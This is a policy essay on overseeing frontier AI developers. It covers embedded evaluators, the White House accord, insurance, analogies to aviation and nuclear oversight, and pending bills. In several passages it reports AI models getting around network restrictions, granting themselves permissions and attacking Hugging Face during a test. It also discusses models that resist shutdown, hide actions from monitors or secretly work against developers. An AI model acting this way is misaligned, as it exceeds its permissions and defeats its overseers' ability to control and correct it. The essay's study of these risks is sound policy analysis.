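In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing of their models and protection of the models' weights, the numbers needed to copy them. Sixteen companies had signed by 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on these commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

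The researchers used only public information, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would get a low score. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as behaviour. Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, for example, lists testing by METR and both governments, but a list of testers does not show how much they could see or whether Anthropic took their advice.

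### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. By late November both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has given up the right to block their reports and can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

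OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the announcements with Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can ask it to remove narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
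| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

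Mowshowitz calls the evaluators credible and the projects worthwhile, but says the evaluators have nothing like an employee's access. They cannot read the company's internal chat, for instance, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. One strong feature of Apollo's terms is that OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

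OpenAI says its procedures balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and it could expand these pilot projects. A second, longer assessment by Transluce is due in early 2027. A fair test of Altman's promise will be whether later agreements let evaluators choose what to investigate.

A dispute at OpenAI already gives reason to worry about candour. In October the company fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who are unsure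 what they may say will probably say less. By contrast, pilots report to NASA partly because the law specifies what will happen to them if they do.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's choosing and paying its own evaluator resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, which would remove the payment but still leave Anthropic to choose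 the evaluators.

### The accord, the task force and the trade commission

The White House accord of 29 September sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire or partner with an outside evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to see that managers fix any problems. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not require companies to publish the evaluators' reports, nor does it specify what a board committee must do about a report of a serious problem.

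OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting the accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. It may well have met the accord, whose wording is loose enough to cover a six-week project. An accord like this can bring in companies that would otherwise do nothing, but it can also let a company get credit for doing less than it had already promised.

The government has not said how it will check whether companies keep to the accord. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord (El Cronista, *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and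 the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

Officials say the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend improvements under existing law, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That review could be useful, because OpenAI was slow to discover the July attack, which suggests that the government can't rely on developers to notice every incident, let alone report it. The administration can extend the task force or pass its work to a permanent agency.

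The FTC is a more plausible source of outside sanctions. It is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. It could obtain records that METR could only request. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, and since June the president has been able to dismiss commissioners at will, so the investigation's independence is uncertain.

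The FTC has no general power to decide whether an AI model is safe, but it can act against a company that misleads the public about its products. That may include a company that advertises a safety practice it doesn't follow. An evaluator who discovered this could give the FTC the evidence it needed. The likely drawback is that lawyers would advise companies to promise less, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach.

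## How advanced AI differs from aircraft, reactors and medicines

Earlier advisory bodies benefited from working in industries where engineers mostly agreed on what a sound part looked like, accidents left evidence, and recommendations were usually still relevant by the time companies acted on them. These conditions are weaker in frontier AI, though in some respects its developers should be easier to oversee than airlines or drug companies.

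Some of the best new evidence comes from the disclosure document that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list risks freely in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so an entry is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks the event is likely.

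### Agreed standards

Investigators of the Alaska Airlines accident could compare the panel with Boeing's design and see that four bolts were missing. No design specifies what an AI model should do in every situation. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard or the outcome of a drug trial.

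Keeping AI tests secret, so that developers can't tailor their models to them, may not improve every test. Dave and colleagues simulated this in a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Secrecy made scores a better guide to customer satisfaction on most tests, but a worse one on a few. The simulation was stylised and the researchers use it to generate hypotheses, so it doesn't show how real developers would behave.

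*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that aviation certifiers acknowledge their existing frameworks don't work for AI systems. It argues that aviation's rules could still apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, for example by requiring each document to state when it is valid and what evidence supports it. Evaluators would then have something definite to check, but a model can still behave differently from what a well-written document specifies.

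The contrast with older industries is easy to overstate, however. INPO graded plants against broad objectives, and the FDA's advisers argued over what counted as a meaningful benefit from a cancer drug. Meanwhile, many questions about an AI company have factual answers, such as who can copy a model's weights or whether a test environment was cut off from the internet. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's conduct with its own safety policies, regulations and the industry's best practices. The company's own policies are the easiest standard to start with, though companies may write vaguer policies if auditors hold them to what they wrote.

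The decision to release a model is harder to check. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An advisory body could disagree but would have trouble proving the company wrong.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

An air crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can study the wreckage. Anthropic warns in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the worst of these happened, nobody would be left to investigate. An oversight body that acts only after accidents is therefore badly suited to the most extreme risks.

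An AI oversight body could still learn from smaller failures. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that most AI accidents could be severe without being catastrophic, and quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they did not have. OpenAI's agents did considerable damage in July 2026, but investigators could read their messages afterwards.

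These near misses are most useful if small failures have the same causes as large ones. In 1974, two crews approaching Dulles misunderstood the same clearance six weeks apart. The first narrowly missed a mountain and the second hit it. An AI agent that breaks out of a test to fool a scorer may have the same fault as one that would later break out to do something much worse. But the hazard at Dulles was the same for both flights, whereas the next AI model may be capable enough to defeat a safeguard that stopped its predecessor.

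Anthropic also warns that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A fall in recorded incidents could then mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better. Pilots also hide mistakes, but this is less of a problem in aviation because their ability to do so doesn't improve much from one generation to the next.

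### The time between releases

The NTSB took nearly 18 months to publish its Alaska Airlines report, and the Transportation Department then had 90 days to reply. If an AI developer released a model every six weeks, it would release 13 during the investigation and two more before the reply was due. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for the company itself to evaluate and safeguard them.

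An AI company's safety culture and decision-making may last through many releases, much as Peach Bottom's weak management lasted through several INPO inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining these slower-changing features in depth at intervals, monitoring fast-changing ones automatically, and carrying out extra reviews after a major release or incident.

Software is also much quicker to repair than aircraft. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them, whereas the FAA took 12 years to issue a rule on fuel tanks. An AI oversight body would lose most of this advantage if it took a year to write its recommendations. The urgent advice that the NTSB issued 37 days after the Washington collision is a better model than its final reports, although quick advice is more likely to be wrong.

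### Shared fate

Nuclear operators inspected one another because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Similarly, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models were not involved.

But AI developers compete for customers far more directly than most utilities did in 1979, when each typically had its own territory. Suppose an accident at one developer costs a rival $3 billion through stricter rules and public distrust, but brings it $5 billion from customers who switch to it. The rival gains $2 billion overall, so it has no financial reason to press for more caution. If a more serious accident cost the rival $10 billion and brought in the same $5 billion, the rival would lose $5 billion overall. Developers may therefore share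 an interest in preventing disasters but not in preventing the smaller accidents that could give warning of them.

Market positions change quickly. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned more than three times what it had earned in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Its growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz attributes this partly to users' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and the strength of a new one from OpenAI. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

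Legislation could make AI developers' interests more alike. The Price-Anderson Act requires owners of large reactors to help pay for one another's worst accidents, but AI developers have no comparable obligation.

### The cost of delaying a release

The strongest test of an advisory body would be whether a developer delays a valuable model on the body's advice. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. If, for illustration, a one-month delay to a release lost a tenth of that month's revenue, it would cost about $540 million.

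In the model of why companies follow advice, this is C. Suppose the company would gain $100 million from the delay anyway, because it would have fewer failures to repair after release. The reputational, commercial and regulatory costs of refusing (R + K + S) would then have to exceed these amounts to make compliance worthwhile:

| Chance that a refusal becomes known | Outside costs needed |
|---|---|
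| 100% | $440 million |
| 50% | $880 million |
| 10% | $4.4 billion |

These sums are large even compared with the fines in new legislation. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, fines would take 44 days to reach $880 million. Lawsuits can also cost a company this much. Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Writers can sue a company that has already copied their books, but people whom a model might harm in future have no loss to sue over yet.

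The $540 million estimate could be too high or too low. Older models would keep earning money during the delay, and some customers would buy the new one later, but others might leave for good. Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so if its computing costs fell in proportion, losing $540 million of revenue would cost it only about $220 million. It probably could not avoid most of those costs, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

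The revenue in the example is at least realistic. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, an average of $5.6 billion a month (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). By 31 October its annualized revenue was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). At that rate, the same one-month delay would cost $675 million. A fine that Congress sets in dollars would deter the company less as its revenue grew.

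Delays are expensive for drug companies too. Vioxx earned Merck about $2.5 billion a year, so a month without a drug like that would cost more than $200 million. American drug companies wait for approval because the law requires it, but British companies in the 1960s also waited for the Dunlop Committee. Their competitors had promised to wait too, so a company that kept its promise did not lose its market to a rival. A delay would cost an AI developer much less if every other developer had to pass the same review.

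### Insurance

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear insurer that sees INPO's grades. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The available insurance policies are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic earned that much about every five and a half hours at its October rate. George Lewin-Smith, who runs a specialist AI insurer, told the paper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

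Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI risks. Hunton reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. Some standard exclusions apply to injuries and property damage, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they may ask developers to bear more of the risk. Anthropic already discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a fixed limit.

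Even a small policy can bring some scrutiny, because insurers often run simulated tests before setting a price. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to help a larger market develop. Developers could also found a mutual insurer, as the nuclear companies did, but there are fewer of them to share a loss. If split equally, a $10 billion claim would cost 26 utilities about $385 million each and six AI developers about $1.7 billion each.

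### A few firms with secrets

Some parts of oversight are easier because only a few companies develop advanced AI. An advisory body could place staff at every leading American developer, and its director could call all their chief executives in a morning. INPO benefited from similarly close contact with nuclear operators. But one company's refusal to cooperate would leave a large gap, and the body would have too few cases to learn statistically which advice works.

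Developers also have good reasons to keep some information private. A competitor that learns a better training method may be able to use it within weeks, whereas one that learns how Boeing builds a wing still needs a factory. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential, but note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. An AI company could let a few auditors read its most valuable secrets on site, under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would then have to rely on the auditors' conclusions, as it does with INPO's.

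National security makes this harder, because officials may want to keep a dangerous capability secret from other countries. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has published advice about nuclear weapons plants for decades, so secrecy does not rule out oversight. A bigger problem is that the government's interests conflict, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did. It buys AI and wants American developers to stay ahead, but it would also have to support an advisory body whose recommendations slowed them down. Developers have reason to fear the government as well as court it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks in Anthropic's filing.

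Oversight across borders needs even more trust. Hatz describes Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that helping with complex safety technology could expose each side's sensitive information. An international AI inspector would face the same difficulty whenever explaining a safety problem meant revealing how the model worked.

### Models that anyone can download

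In 1937 the FDA recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of a poisonous medicine. Nobody could recover an AI model this way after its developer had published the weights, because users could keep copying them. An investigator might find a serious flaw and persuade the developer to correct it, but the old version would still be in circulation.

Users can also remove safeguards. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. But further training can remove the controls inside a model. Controls on the service that runs the model, such as limits on what an account can do, may survive, but they don't affect people who run the model on their own machines. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable government that runs its own models.

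An advisory body can at least test published models without anyone's permission, much as the American Medical Association's chemists could test a medicine they had bought. Ideally it should test them before publication, when the developer can still act on the results, but that would again require the developer's cooperation.

### Whether the analogies mislead

Critics think these differences make comparisons with older industries more harmful than helpful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and summarises the main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and people disagree about AI's dangers much more than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. A government that copied the IAEA might spend years building an agency to inspect the wrong things.

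Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. People can use it to find concepts, consider a wider range of policies, and learn about possible failures. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Ansari similarly finds that neither drug monitoring nor aviation reporting matches AI closely, but recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, as aviation does.

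Defenders of the analogies sometimes overstate their case. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI causes different harms from aircraft and medicines but that the reasons for regulating them are the same. It credits regulation and international safety protocols with helping to make aviation more than a thousand times safer. Regulation was only one of several causes, so the figure does not show what regulation would achieve for AI.

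Both sides have a point, because some of the evidence depends on the technology and some mainly on people's incentives. The NTSB could wait years for the FAA to act partly because airlines would still be flying the same aircraft, but the lenient auditors in Gujarat would have had the same incentives if their clients had been AI developers.

| Finding from older industries | What it mainly depends on | Likely to hold for frontier AI? |
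|---|---|---|
| Auditors are lenient when companies choose and pay them | The auditor's wish for more work | Yes |
| People report less when they expect punishment | Fear of losing a licence or job | Yes |
| Companies press one another to be careful | Shared losses and limited rivalry | Partly, mainly for large disasters |
| Old recommendations still reduce risk years later | Equipment that changes slowly | Sometimes, for management and security |
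| Recipients carry out about four-fifths of closed NTSB recommendations | The FAA's powers and the cost of each change | No reason to expect a similar rate |

The choice of analogy also matters. Ansari thinks the closest match for monitoring everyday AI use is the system banks use to detect money laundering, because both involve huge numbers of small transactions that pass through a limited number of companies. The law requires banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments, so someone who started from that analogy would probably be less hopeful about purely voluntary oversight than someone who started from INPO.

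## Which powers to give an AI body: the rival proposals

People who draw on different analogies propose different powers for an AI body. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws on accounting and wants standards and audits without a regulator. Senator Markey wants investigators who would work much as the NTSB's do. Other members of Congress want officials to be able to stop a release, as the FDA can keep a drug off the market. None of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026.

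| Proposal | How it would get information | Who could delay a release | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadinis's standards board | Auditors check developers against a written standard | The developer | It fails the audit |
| Markey's investigations board | Subpoenas and voluntary near-miss reports | The developer | The board can publish its findings |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Access rules in the bill | The developer | No penalty |
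| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits, licensed evaluators, incident reports | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | Review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | The NSA, for up to 60 days or until the developer follows its advice | It generally may not deploy the model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security, but only after an incident | Fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

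### Standards and audits without a regulator

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that any federal AI regulator would now answer to the White House, because the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will. He applies this argument to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's proposal for an office that could block a model's release, and a Treasury plan for an industry body that reports to a Treasury official. In each case, the president could fire the official in charge.

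Gadinis also thinks companies already do much of what a regulator would ask. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies cannot prove to outsiders that they follow their own procedures, so he wants an independent board to write a standard and auditors to check whether each developer meets it.

His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. Professional bodies founded its predecessor in 1973, and for about 25 years it operated like a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members now work full-time, have no ties to accounting firms, and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group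 of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use the standards.

This would be a good way to stop a president from rewriting a safety standard. The accounting precedent is weaker evidence that companies would follow one voluntarily, because accounting standards get most of their force from governments requiring them. The accounting standards body reformed itself only when the SEC withheld recognition. Auditors needed supervision too. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with false accounts that its auditor had approved, Congress created a board with the power to inspect and discipline auditors.

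The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the White House accord qualified support for similar reasons. Companies can change their controls as models change, and they don't have to wait for the government to license an auditor. The FTC may be able to punish companies that break a public promise. After an accident, audits could also help a court decide whether a company had been reckless or had missed a danger that nobody knew to look for.

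Cato worries that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined, since it does not specify which sanctions officials may use or whether a company that passes its audit is safe from them. Officials might again use export controls, as they did against Anthropic. A new developer that had not signed the accord would also have no obligations under it, unless courts came to treat it as the industry's standard of care. These complaints are sensible, but Cato is too relaxed about auditors. It counts a company's freedom to choose its own as an advantage, although auditors in Gujarat routinely filed false reports when factories chose and paid them.

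### Investigation without enforcement power

Markey's bill would create a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Its supporters point out that AI companies now largely investigate their own breaches. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would examine major cybersecurity incidents, near misses, weaknesses that many organisations share, and failures by regulators. It would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised scheme for individuals and organisations to report near misses.

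The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for subpoena power. The METR and Redwood reviewers did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Senator Josh Hawley alleges that the company knew and let the tests continue, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He also complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. The reviewers had no authority to demand internal messages or question staff under oath. A board with those powers might establish whether Hawley's allegation is true.

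The bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act of November 2026, from Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres, would put a similar board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases but would open one only if a majority of its members voted to, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The NTSB, by contrast, must investigate civil aircraft accidents. The new board would also be in the same department as the Cyber Safety Review Board, which never reviewed the attack it was created to examine.

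ExecutiveGov and Infosecurity Magazine mention no duty to respond to recommendations in their descriptions of either board. If there is no such duty, a developer could ignore a recommendation without explaining why. Both bills also concentrate on cybersecurity, so neither board would be an obvious choice to investigate if a model helped someone make a dangerous biological virus without breaking into any computer.

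### Compulsory audits and orders to stop

Supporters of regulation such as Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubt that companies will put the public first unless someone can make them (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). Representative Josh Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2024 that the FDA's control over market entry lets it make companies produce evidence they might otherwise never collect.

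The most detailed of the bills is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026. Its requirements have several tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted version of the audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed evaluator, with access to unredacted records at any time. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

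In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. Because the company only said it supported parts of the bill, we can't tell from this whether it would accept an order to stop a release.

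The bill's safety test is permissive. Evaluators would ask whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the expected damage. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage would be $50 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster that large, particularly if the benefits went mainly to the developer's customers.

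A further weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that developers would choose and pay their own yearly auditors, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed evaluators would face stricter rules. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give evaluators a strong reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

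The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in a year. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut such a system down, and Homeland Security could order them to use it if, for instance, the system resisted a shutdown or hid its actions from monitors. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by disabling one capability or limiting access, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Braithwaite recommends that regulators have a range of milder measures like these.

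But the bill covers an incident only if it occurs outside structured testing and involves a system already offered to outsiders. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that it is unclear whether the bill would cover a similar incident. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January 2027, but in late November it was still in committee.

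### Laws that already carry penalties

Several governments have given themselves the power to fine frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $60 billion in revenue could be fined $1.8 billion, about four times the $440 million net cost of a one-month delay in the previous section's example.

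California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, so the law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. It does not let the state block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the largest developers, and the laws are too new to show whether penalties change their behavior.

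Congress could also weaken the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targeted. The bill's supporters want to avoid different rules in each state, which would burden companies that sell the same model everywhere. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

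In December, House Democrats promised new AI rules while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing the existing ones, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Both parties could be right, since an agency can leave its powers unused, as the FDA did with fines for unreported trials.

### An international agency

National laws do not reach a developer that neither operates nor sells in the country. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. That is more authority than the IAEA has, since it cannot restrict what a government does with its own reactors. States that have refused for decades to give nuclear inspectors such powers are unlikely to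 give them to AI inspectors soon.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a more modest proposal, modelled partly on ICAO. An international body would certify countries whose governments supervised AI developers properly, instead of inspecting the developers itself. Member countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal borrows this threat of lost market access from aviation, where an airport can turn away an aircraft with the wrong registration. The threat would be hard to apply to AI because a customs officer cannot easily tell which model helped to design a product. The plan would also need the United States and China to accept judgements about their own supervision.

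### A fault found a week before release

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. A developer plans to release a model in seven days. An outside evaluator finds that in 3 of 50 test runs the model bypassed the controls that limit which computers it can reach. The evaluator wants to delay the release. The developer replies that the test was unrealistic and that its monitoring would catch the behaviour in ordinary use.

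Under private standards and audits, the evaluator reports its findings to the managers and perhaps to the directors who oversee safety. If the directors side with the managers, the release goes ahead. The evaluator can warn the public if its contract, which the developer helped to write, allows it. It might also refuse to certify the developer at the next audit, months later.

Under an investigative board like Markey's, the evaluator could file a near-miss report, but the report might not qualify because nothing has happened yet outside a test. The board could subpoena the test results, but it could hardly finish an investigation in a week. Its influence would come mainly from the prospect of a later investigation. If the model went on to break into a hospital's network, investigators could find the warning and the managers' reasons for dismissing it. But managers who sincerely believe the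 evaluator is wrong would expect never to hear from the board.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can stop the release. It must do so within 72 hours, leaving the Secretary at least four days to act. A provisional order can suspend the release for up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.

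| | Private standards and audits | Investigative board | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the fault before release? | Managers and possibly directors | Managers, and the board if somebody reports it | Managers, and the Commerce Secretary if the evaluator refers it |
| Who must answer? | Nobody outside the company can insist on a reply | The developer must answer a subpoena, but not the warning | The developer must obey an order, and the Secretary must justify it at a hearing if challenged |
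| Who can delay the release? | The developer | The developer | The developer or the Secretary |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The evaluator might honestly conclude that three escapes in 50 runs do not meet that definition. It would then record the fault and recommend a fix, but the developer could still release the model because there would be no emergency order to stop it. An evaluator that wanted to keep the developer as a client might also be slow to conclude that a risk is catastrophic, since that would trigger a referral.

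The fines may not be large enough either. In the earlier example, a developer gained $440 million by refusing a one-month delay. Thirty days of fines at $10 million would total $300 million, unless the government counted several violations a day. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations would probably worry executives more.

Of the other two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because the fault appeared in a test of an unreleased model. Under the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with Representative Mike Lawler, the NSA would already have been reviewing the model for its potential to enable cyberattacks or help people make weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a staff shortage could let a dangerous model through.

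Congress could improve the investigative board's position without giving it power over releases. The law could require the developer to answer an evaluator's serious warning in writing before release, with reasons and an executive's signature, and to send the board a copy. Nobody could force a delay, but the managers would have to state their reasons while they could still reconsider them.

### Objections to enforcement power

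Gadinis is right that a president could misuse an AI regulator. But the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without any AI statute, so the government can restrict models even if an AI body has no powers. A law could even limit what officials do. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They would need written findings for a final order, bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing, and face court review. They could still avoid these limits by citing another reason, such as export control.

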